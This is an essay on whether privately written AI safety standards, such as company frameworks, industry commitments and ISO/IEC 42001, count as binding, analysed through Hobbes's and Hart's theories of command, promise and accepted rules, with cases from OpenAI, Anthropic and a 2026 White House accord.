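# When privately set safety standards count as binding authority

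## Private safety standards and three senses of "binding"

A privately set standard is a rule of conduct written by a body outside the state, such as a company, a trade group or a standards organisation. Such rules are old. Medieval guilds policed the quality of their members' goods, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants founded an institute to inspect their own reactors. Many of the safety rules that AI developers say they follow are also privately set. The developers wrote some of them alone, agreed on others among themselves, and adopted others from technical committees.

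It is hard to settle whether such a rule is binding because people use the word in different senses, and claims that seem to conflict can all be true. A journalist who calls a code "non-binding" usually means that no court will enforce it. An engineer whose training run has just stopped because of that code may well find it binding. A critic can accept both claims and still deny that the company had the right to decide the matter for everyone else.

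### Standards, codes and company frameworks

A consensus standard is a technical document that a standards organisation adopts under its own procedure. A current example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, dated 18 December 2023, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC 2023). According to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), it covers how to establish, run and continually improve an "AI management system", roughly the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. It does not limit what a model may be able to do. Chatterjee's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) described it as a voluntary process standard. Organisations can choose whether to adopt it and whether to have an outside certifier confirm that they have.

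An industry code is a set of rules that several firms agree to follow. In May 2024, at an online summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the Gulf, and Samsung and Zhipu.ai in Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*.

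Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI already had one. Its second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model would significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical model would open an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, and its policy is to halt further development until it has worked out what those should be. An internal Safety Advisory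 Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

Safety standards can be private to different degrees. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on its own website under the label "Guidance", and officials added further companies to the list up to February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the same text as a proposal from a private-sector company in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), although the entry's summary presents it as an announcement on behalf of two governments. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that 27 countries and the European Union set themselves the aim of developing shared risk thresholds on the summit's last day, so states and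 firms were working on the same subject in the same week. Even a single company's framework has some public input, as OpenAI lists the US government and "legal and policy mandates" among the sources it uses to decide which risks to track.

### Effective, legally binding, legitimate

A rule is effective when people comply with it. It is legally binding when the law requires them to comply. It is legitimate when they have good reason to accept the rule-maker's decisions. A developer may have excellent reasons to follow a sensible rule no matter who wrote it, but a rule-maker's legitimacy gives the developer reason to comply even when it would have decided differently.

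OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a fair example of effectiveness. The company held back a good part of its research on Astra, a model it had not yet released, until the work could meet a tougher security standard (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that until the training runs met the requirements "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The company's requirements stopped work, but that leaves open whether any law demanded the stop and whether anyone outside OpenAI had reason to accept its judgement of what was safe enough.

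Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose the only supplier of an indispensable chip tells its customers to run its in-house test on every model, and they all do because they need the chips. The rule is effective, but it has neither of the other properties, because no law requires the test and the supplier knows less about model safety than its customers do.

Now imagine that a legislature once ordered every developer to run a particular test, and that newer models have since made the test meaningless. Nobody runs it, no prosecutor minds, and the legislators never understood the subject. The legal duty is still there. (Anyone who thinks that a democratic vote is enough to earn obedience can put a dictator's decree in place of the statute.)

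One real case comes close to legitimacy alone. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers voluntarily agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Suppose the institute's staff were better judges than the developers of which models needed testing and when, which the companies might well dispute. Then the developers had good reason to defer to the institute, but most had not done so, and the institute had no legal power to make them.

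Each property requires different evidence. Observation settles whether a rule is effective, and the answer is usually "partly". Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives the example of model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models. Meta disclosed the training data in the card for its first LLaMA model but left it out for Llama 2. Whether a rule is legally binding depends on a particular legal system's tests, so the answer can differ between the European Union and California. Whether a rule is legitimate has to be argued, and the answer may depend on who is being asked to follow it. A start-up without a safety team could have reason to defer to a committee of specialists, while a laboratory that employs most of the specialists might not.

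OpenAI divides its documents along one of these lines. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet the baseline requirements of California's and the European Union's rules for advanced models. When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires. Those extra practices may be fully effective, but their effectiveness does not determine their legal standing.

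### Advice, threats, promises and market pressure

Advice is one of several other things that move developers to act and are easily mistaken for binding rules. It leaves the decision with the person who receives it. A developer who reads ISO/IEC 42001 and adopts only the half it likes has treated it as advice, and someone who merely offers advice cannot object to that. Gupta thought one could describe AI standards generally in this way, as guidance for companies, although a public database already held almost 300 of them. Whoever issues a binding rule asks people to comply even if they have not first satisfied themselves that the rule is right. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, called the first "counsel" and the second "command".

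A threat can secure the same conduct as a rule by penalizing refusal. Someone who hands a wallet to a robber is forced to in the everyday sense, but has no duty to and would do no wrong by running away. Some of the industry's self-regulation looks like a response to a milder threat. Gupta reads the AI Elections Accord, a set of voluntary commitments against deceptive election content, as an attempt by companies to head off government measures they might like less. If that was the motive, it explains why firms signed, but it gives no independent reason to think they have a duty to comply. The motive also lasts only as long as legislation remains a prospect.

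Promises are harder to tell apart from rules, because a promise also creates an obligation. But it obliges only the person who makes it, and the person who receives it can release them from it. A rule can apply to people who never agreed to it. The Seoul commitments are promises in form, so they oblige only the developers that signed them. Parts of a company's framework may not even be promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

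A company can also act on a stated intention for years without owing that to anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The announcement is good evidence of what OpenAI is willing to do, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would wrong someone by ending the pilot.

Market pressure can arise without anyone imposing it. If large customers prefer certified suppliers, a firm without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate loses business, but it has not violated anything. Firms also copy each other. In another of Gupta's examples, Facebook and Instagram adopted verification marks for accounts after Twitter introduced them, which hardly shows that Facebook accepted Twitter's authority. Market pressure can also discourage caution. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,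 also from November 2026, describes how the company paused the training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

### The sample clause and its four stages

These distinctions are easier to keep straight with one rule in view:

> No model that reaches capability level H leaves the laboratory until control C is in place.

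Call it the sample clause. It is a stripped-down version of what OpenAI undertakes for its High threshold. H might be the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and C a set of safeguards against misuse. The wording stays the same while its backing changes:

1. One company publishes the clause.
2. Five of its six rivals publish the same clause. The sixth publishes nothing.
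3. A standards body adopts the clause.
4. A statute or a court refers to it.

At stage 1, people dispute whether a company can bind itself at all, since it can delete whatever it wrote. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". Axios reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time. The changes Axios described tightened the company's practice, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to revise the text before any model reached that level. But the company could use the same power to loosen the framework. For its engineers, the clause is an instruction from their employer, and nobody doubts that it can bind them. The open question is whether the company itself owes compliance to anyone.

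At stage 2, a disagreement arises about whether the industry now has a rule or only six companies with similar policies. The answer may determine whether the others can accuse the sixth rival of doing wrong or can only wish that it would join. Its silence could also weaken the others' commitments. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must then announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than that developer.

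It is also unclear when two companies' published clauses are the same. OpenAI wants to build shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. If each company defines H privately, identical sentences might amount to six different rules.

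A standards body at stage 3 has a formal procedure and a committee of specialists. Some would say that this gives every developer, including the sixth rival, a reason to defer that no competitor's policy could give. Others would ask who sits on the committee. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* includes the complaint that industry participants in the working groups have incentives to keep specifications loose, and that the bodies often lack the money for the task. If the people who define C work for the companies that must install it, the committee's approval may add little to what those companies have already said.

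By stage 4 the state is involved, and some developers want it to be. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to enact safety and security requirements. Voluntary practices have become legal duties before. Gupta recalls that social media platforms set up complaint procedures voluntarily before the European Union's Digital Services Act required them. A rule can also reach stage 4 without going through the intermediate stages. The European bodies responsible for writing the detailed standards for the EU's AI Act missed their August 2025 deadline, and Just Security argues that where official specifications are missing, a provider's own documentation tends to define what the law means in practice.

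The law can refer to a private standard in very different ways. European legislators used a recital in the AI Act's preamble to encourage developers of open-source tools to adopt practices such as model cards. Under California's SB 53, developers must answer for departures from frameworks they wrote themselves. A judge might cite the sample clause only as evidence of what a careful company does. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether, in cases like these, the clause has become law or remains a private text to which the law attaches consequences. The answer matters when somebody edits the text. If the standards body softens C the following year, the legal duty may soften too, without a vote by legislators, or it may stay fixed at the version the legislators had in front of them.

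## Hobbes on command, counsel and promises to oneself

Thomas Hobbes argued that a text becomes law only when it is commanded by someone its readers are already obliged to obey. If he was right, the sample clause is not law at any of its first three stages, however sensible it is and however many companies follow it. He gave his reasons, some more convincing than others, in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after nearly a decade of civil war in England.

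### Command and counsel

In chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes defines a command as an instruction given "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel comes with reasons why following it would benefit the listener. The same words can express either. A laboratory director who tells an engineer "Stop the run" may be giving an order, or may be summing up ten minutes of evidence that the run is going wrong. Hobbes complained that readers confuse the two because they look at the wording and ignore the circumstances.

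Hobbes thought that only a command can oblige, and that people may be obliged to obey one if they have covenanted to do so. (A covenant is an agreement that at least one side will perform later.) He argued that nobody is obliged to take advice, because whoever ignores it hurts only himself. That reason fits AI badly, since a developer who ignores good advice about biological weapons mostly endangers other people. This danger is a reason to turn the advice into a command, but it doesn't show that the advice already is one. Hobbes added that people can turn another person's advice into a command themselves by covenanting to follow it.

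A blog commentary by dhalikias points out that Hobbes gave two different tests for distinguishing commands from advice. In an earlier statement, people follow a command because it is the commander's will, and they follow advice because its content is sound. *Leviathan* adds that a commander seeks his own benefit and an adviser seeks the listener's. The addition gives odd results for safety rules, since a law that makes miners wear helmets is for the miners' good yet is more than advice. Hobbes could reply that a sovereign benefits from having healthy subjects, but the earlier test is clearer.

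The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built on Hobbes's definition in his 1982 essay "Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons" (published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, 1997). A commander wants the hearer to stop weighing the matter and act, and Hart called reasons that work this way "peremptory". A commander also wants his say-so to count whatever he orders. A sergeant who tells a soldier to dig a trench in the morning and fill it in at night expects the soldier to have the same reason to obey both times. Hart called such a reason "content-independent", since it comes from who gave the order and not from the merit of what the order requires.

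We can test whether a developer treats the sample clause as advice by changing what it requires. Suppose its author replaces control C with one that most engineers think is slightly worse. A developer who complains but still installs the new control believes there is a content-independent reason to comply, while one who stops complying was treating the clause as advice.

Whether such reasons exist is disputed, even for law. Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that people do have reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these reasons sometimes amount to an obligation, though Hobbes wanted the obligation to hold much more generally.

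### Who has authorised whom

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says a command is law only when the speaker addresses it to "one formerly obliged to obey him", where "formerly" means "already". This condition distinguishes law from a robber's commands. The obligation to obey must exist before the first law, so no law can have created it.

Hobbes traced the sovereign's authority to authorisation by the subjects. Chapter 16 of *Leviathan* compares representatives to stage actors, who speak words that belong to an author. People who authorise an agent likewise own what the agent does for them, as clients own a contract that a lawyer signs for them. Chapter 17 applies this to the state. Each person covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, and to own whatever that ruler does, on condition that the others do the same. The ruler is not a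 party to the covenant and so cannot break it. Hobbes concluded in *Part II* that every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, and therefore has no ground to call any of it unjust.

Few readers today would go that far, but they could still accept the more modest idea that a ruler's say-so obliges only people who have given the ruler the standing to decide. Hobbes applied this idea to majorities as well. He held that anyone who joins an assembly tacitly agrees to accept what most of its members decide. People who stay away haven't agreed to anything, although Hobbes warned that the members may then treat them as enemies.

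Companies and trade groups fall under chapter 22, on associations within the state. Sovereigns chartered some of these, such as the merchant companies of Hobbes's day, and limited what their governors could order. Private people formed others among themselves, which are lawful as long as the state allows them. Hobbes's example is the household, whose head may give orders to children and servants only as far as the law permits. A modern corporation resembles both kinds, since it is created under a law of incorporation but largely runs its own affairs. Either way, its managers may give orders to its own staff but not to a competitor's.

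### The argument, premise by premise

From these materials one can build an argument that a company's safety framework is not law:

1. A rule is law only if someone commands it.
2. A command is law only for people who were already obliged to obey the commander.
3. The only one whom everybody in a state is already obliged to obey is the sovereign, or someone to whom the sovereign has given power to command.
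4. No AI company is the sovereign, and none holds such a power over other developers.
5. Nobody can be obliged to obey himself, because whoever can bind can also release.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that a company's framework is not law for other developers, and premises 1, 2 and 5 imply that it isn't law for the company that wrote it either.

Premise 1 is too broad, because many laws do not order anyone to do anything. Some set out how to make a valid will, for example, and Hart used laws of this kind against command theories in "The Variety of Laws", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. But the sample clause imposes a duty, so a defender of the argument can limit the premise to rules that impose duties without changing the conclusion.

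Premise 2 requires a prior obligation, which separates law from a robber's threat, and that seems right. But hardly anyone has ever covenanted to obey a government. Hobbes relied on tacit consent, which people give by living under a ruler's protection. If consent is that easy to give, a critic may ask why a small developer that uses a large one's software and attends its trade group has not consented to the large one's safety rules. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, which answers the critic because no AI company protects its rivals from violence or settles their lawsuits.

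Premise 3 assumes a single, undivided sovereign, which makes it weak in countries with separate branches of government. Premise 4 is largely a matter of fact. A company can have great power over another company without having authority over it, as with the chip supplier that imposes the pointless test on its customers. But a legislature could give a private body the authority to make rules for others, and the premise would then be false for that body.

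Premise 5 comes from a passage in chapter 26 on whether the sovereign is subject to his own laws. Hobbes argued that because a sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, he "was free before" he repealed it. He then generalized that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". For example, a borrower cannot cancel a debt by deciding to, but the lender can. Someone who "owes" money to himself is both borrower and lender, so he can cancel the debt whenever he likes, which means it does not bind him.

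This argument has a gap, because being able to free yourself tomorrow does not obviously make you free today. A tenant who can leave at a month's notice still owes this month's rent. The reply is that the tenant owes the rent to a landlord, who could waive it but has not, and that without a landlord the rent would be owed to nobody.

A company is also more than one person. A chief executive may be unable to set aside a rule the board has adopted, and an engineer is even less likely to be able to. For them the framework is a command from someone they have agreed to obey, and Hobbes's argument does not change that. But the board can release everyone at once, so each officer can be obliged to follow the framework even though the company as a whole is not.

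### The sample clause at its first three stages

At stage 1, when a single company publishes the clause, the clause binds the staff, but the company itself has only announced a decision. Outsiders can predict the company's conduct from the announcement and complain if it changes its mind, but on this account they cannot say it disobeyed anyone.

At stage 2, five rivals publish the same clause. If each company addresses the clause only to itself, each can still release itself, so none of the six is bound. It would be different if they promised one another to comply. Hobbes thought that covenants oblige, but he made an exception where no common power can enforce them. In that condition, a reasonable suspicion that the others will not perform makes the covenant void, because whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Companies in one country have courts above them, so the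 exception applies only if their agreement is too vague for a court to enforce or if some of the parties are out of its reach. Even a valid covenant would not bind the sixth rival, which has stayed silent and promised nothing to anyone.

Hobbes would probably have wondered why the companies needed a code. He thought leagues among subjects of the same state were unnecessary, because the sovereign already secures everyone's rights, and unlawful if their purpose was evil or secret. An open safety code is not unlawful on those grounds, but its existence suggests that the companies think the sovereign has left something undone.

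A standards body adopts the clause at stage 3 and brings expertise to it. For Hobbes, that expertise improves the clause as counsel, but the clause is still only counsel. In chapter 26 he allows that learned writers may be right about what the law should be, but says that without the state's authority this "maketh not their opinions law, be they never so true". He also held that a good counsellor's interests must not conflict with those of the person he advises. A committee drawn from the regulated companies could fail that test.

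Developers could still turn a committee's advice into a command for themselves by signing a contract to install whatever version of C the committee adopts. They would then have a content-independent reason to follow the next version before anybody had written it. Participants in a committee that publishes voluntary documents have agreed only to let the majority settle the text, not to install anything.

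### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied the pledge to a security standard called ASL-3, meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed this protection, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and established that it was sufficient.

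Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general pledge. Anthropic now commits itself to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors and on "highly capable" models, roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
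- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.

If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that overall risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful one stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation had also played a part. Hobbes reasoned similarly in chapter 15, where he wrote that someone who keeps all his promises where nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". He concluded that people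 need a common power over them, and Anthropic drew a similar conclusion. Its 2026 policy states that third-party governance of all relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Those recommendations are counsel in Hobbes's terms, because Anthropic offers them to other companies with reasons.

Critics disagree about how firm Anthropic's old pledge was. Its text was not quite unconditional, although a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* maintains that Anthropic had presented it that way and that making it conditional was therefore a massive change. A footnote in the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and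 press the US government to act. In February 2026 the company conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it removed the pledge by amending the policy rather than using the footnote.

The amendment procedure makes the case a good illustration of premise 5. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's risk reports. Nobody outside the company has to agree. In 2025 Anthropic committed to publishing each new version before it took effect. Since February 2026 it has committed to publishing "prior to or on its effective date", so the equivalent of the tenant's month of notice can be zero days.

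Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version of the policy, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is in force unless the company has replaced it since. In it, Anthropic keeps the commitments about competitors and also states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, a point that goes back to a revision in April. Anthropic (2026) described that revision as a clarification, since the company had always remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. This is true, and it is also Hobbes's point, because a company that is free to pause whenever it thinks fit is also free not to pause.

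Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in late November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. This came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. Anyone who cares mainly about conduct may find this reassuring, but it is not evidence of an obligation, since the company was free to end the delay whenever it chose.

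Anthropic handles its targets for future safety work similarly. It calls them "public goals" rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company judged it had met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months early, and that it took the goal off the list two weeks later. The judgement may well be correct, but Hobbes would object that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause. Anthropic has partly accepted this by inviting outside review of its risk reports.

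### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A head of state's signature on a safety standard raises the question of whether he commanded anything.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that the companies committed to set up. The first is internal monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not name a government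 auditor or a common method of testing.

The accord is worded as a joint declaration. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as committed to the controls "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", and as thinking that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. People don't talk this way about something they have just been ordered to do. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also reported the accord as voluntary.

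The list of signers is better evidence than the wording of whether the accord was a command. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the meeting and did not sign. People don't have to sign a command to be bound by it, so if the president had commanded the four layers and had the authority to do so, Nadella and Su would have been bound anyway.

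On the same day, Trump issued an executive order directing the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days. By Hobbes's test, this order was a command, unlike the accord on dangerous models. Federal agencies were already obliged to follow the president's lawful orders, whether or not they thought the new name was an improvement.

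Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It could be morally binding if the companies made promises to him or to each other. The comparison to a constitution is hard to defend, because a constitution normally applies to people who did not sign it.

Some of what the accord describes has since happened. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assess its systems. Six METR employees would get much the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company could demand redactions only in categories set in advance. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* presents this as keeping both the accord and an earlier pledge by Amodei. The earlier pledge makes it hard to tell how much the accord contributed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic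 had committed to outside evaluators "voluntarily and unilaterally", and that the accord then advocated similar steps for the industry. He also proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development.

### A government that says nothing

Governments more often leave an industry's habits alone, and Hobbes thought that a ruler's silence could sometimes make law. In his view, a long-standing custom gets its legal authority from "the will of the sovereign signified by his silence", not from its age, as lawyers of his time held. The custom therefore stops being law as soon as the sovereign says otherwise. If every large developer had followed the sample clause for twenty years and no government had objected, someone might conclude that the government had tacitly commanded it.

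The best reason to resist the view that a sovereign's silence always turns an industry's practice into law comes from Hobbes himself. In chapter 21 he wrote that subjects are free to do as they please wherever the law is silent. That freedom would disappear if silence made every common habit compulsory. His claim that silence can turn custom into law is therefore consistent with chapter 21 only if silence counts as consent in special circumstances. Hobbes was writing about customs that people already treated as law, for instance by relying on them in court, and that the sovereign could have abolished. A ruler accepts a custom as a rule when he knows his judges are deciding cases by it and lets them continue, but he doesn't make six o'clock a required opening time just by knowing that most bakers open then.

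The sample clause could cross that line if judges began to decide cases by it and the legislature revised the surrounding law several times but left their decisions alone. Present safety frameworks are far from this. Anthropic's first dates only from 2023, and companies rewrite their frameworks too often for a settled custom to form. Governments have not been silent about them either. The British government published the Seoul commitments under the label "Guidance", and the White House presented its accord as voluntary. It makes little sense to infer a tacit command from officials who have said they are not giving one.

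### Divided government

Silence is even harder to interpret where no single person or assembly rules. The US Congress may fail to act on a safety practice because its members approve of it, because they have never heard of it, or because the two chambers cannot agree, in which case the silence reflects no will.

This is part of a larger objection to premise 3. Modern states divide power among legislatures, executives and courts, and limit each by law. Hobbes thought this would lead to civil war. He argued in chapter 29 that if laws stand above the sovereign, there must be a judge above him to apply them, and this judge is then the real sovereign. Either the judge is free of the law, or there must be another judge above that one, "and so continually without end". The history of constitutional government is evidence against this argument. Courts can restrain a president, a president appoints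 judges, and a legislature can remove either of them, so each body answers to another and none has to be supreme.

The argument about company frameworks can still hold after this correction if premise 3 refers to whichever bodies the constitution empowers to make law, since AI companies are not among them. But an accepted constitutional rule, rather than a command, would then determine who the lawmakers are, and this is where Hart thought command theories fail.

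Divided government also weakens premise 5. A state with separate branches can bind itself because one branch can hold another to the rules. A company could try to copy this by giving an independent body a veto that the board cannot take back. Anthropic has taken a small step toward this. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove these powers.

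### Promises to other people

People bind themselves by making promises to others, and only the recipient can release them. Hobbes agreed. Keeping covenants is one of his laws of nature, and he defines injustice as breaking one. This is consistent with premise 5, because someone who makes a promise to another person is not bound only to himself. Hart noticed that a promise also gives a content-independent reason. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house has a reason to turn up that doesn't depend on whether moving was a good idea.

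So the question for a company's framework is whether the company promised anything to anyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments when it changed its policy, and that some now think such commitments from any laboratory are worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Anthropic encouraged this reading by calling the policy a "public commitment". The amendment procedure and the company's statement that it always meant the policy to be a "living document" count against this reading. Readers of the full text had warning that the terms could change.

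Hobbes would have sided with Anthropic here. He held that a bare promise to give something in the future, with nothing received in return, is not binding. Most people today would find that too lenient, particularly when others have relied on the promise, as some people probably did on Anthropic's. Amodei writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. An engineer who turned down another offer because of the pledge to pause has a stronger complaint than a member of the public who merely approved of it.

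Governments may also have a claim. Anthropic said in 2025 that its policy helped satisfy the commitments it made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. To the extent that those commitments were promises to governments, Anthropic could not release itself from them by rewriting its policy. It is unclear whether the new version falls short of them, because the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds.

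A promise of this kind would create an obligation for Anthropic without making its policy law. But if the promise is made to the public at large, no particular person can release Anthropic from it or bring a claim. A legislature can solve this problem by appointing someone to enforce companies' published frameworks, as California did with SB 53.

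## Hart on accepted rules and the officials who recognise law

Hobbes based law on a ruler whom the subjects had authorised. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, also based law on a ruler but did not require the subjects' authorisation. For Austin, a law was a general order, backed by a threat, from a person or body that most people in a society habitually obey and that habitually obeys nobody else. An observer can find out whether such a person or body exists, so Austin did not have to suppose that anyone had made a covenant.

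H. L. A. Hart criticised this model in detail in *The Concept of Law* (1961) and based his own account on what it left out. He thought law rests on rules that people accept. An industry's shared standards are therefore more likely to bind someone on Hart's account than on Hobbes's, although Hart set a demanding test for calling them law.

### Austin's orders and the gunman

Austin's model suits criminal statutes best. In *The Variety of Laws*, Hart grouped the laws that do not fit the model according to their content, their origin and the people they apply to. Laws about wills and contracts give people powers rather than orders. Customary rules arose without anyone issuing them. And a statute commonly applies to the legislators who passed it, whereas people normally give orders to others.

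Hart also objected that Austin's model cannot explain succession. In *Sovereign and Subject*, he imagined a king called Rex whose subjects habitually obey him. This habit is only a collection of facts about individuals, like the habits of people who each happen to go to the tavern on Saturday night. When Rex dies and his eldest son issues a first order, nobody has a habit of obeying the son yet. The order can already be law only if people accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds, and Austin's model has no place for such a rule.

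The objection about legislators also bears on Hobbes's claim that nobody can bind himself. Austin's defenders can say that legislators, acting officially, give orders to themselves as private individuals. Hart accepted this distinction, but he replied in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that legislators have an official capacity only because a rule lays down how to legislate. The same is true of a company's directors, who can amend a safety framework only by following the procedure that gives their votes effect. Until they do, the framework applies to them as much as to the engineers. Hobbes could still object that the directors are free to use that procedure whenever they choose.

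Hart's best-known example is a gunman who tells someone to hand over his money. We would say that the victim "was obliged" to pay, mainly to describe his beliefs and motives, since he expected something worse if he refused. We would not say this if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him. In neither case did the victim have an obligation to pay. Conversely, a man whom the army has called up still has an obligation to report for service even if he has bribed the police and has nothing to fear.

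Hart rejected the theory that statements about obligations are predictions of punishment, because an obligation can remain even when the prediction is false. The theory also overlooks the fact that when someone breaks a rule, others treat the breach as their justification for punishing him, and not just as a sign that he will be punished.

The customers who run the chip supplier's pointless test are obliged to do so in the same sense. If a second supplier opened, they could drop the test without feeling they had done anything wrong.

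### Habits, rules and obligations

Hart held that a group has a social rule when its members generally behave in a certain way and also treat that behaviour as a standard. They judge themselves by the standard, criticise people who depart from it, and regard that criticism as justified. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. People who lack this attitude may all do the same thing, but they don't have a rule about it.

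Hart used a traffic light to explain the difference between observing a regularity and accepting a rule. Someone who watches a junction for long enough can learn that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop and grounds for complaint against a driver who doesn't. An observer who records only what the cars do will miss this. An observer can also report that the drivers accept a rule without accepting it himself, which is roughly the position of a journalist who writes about AI companies.

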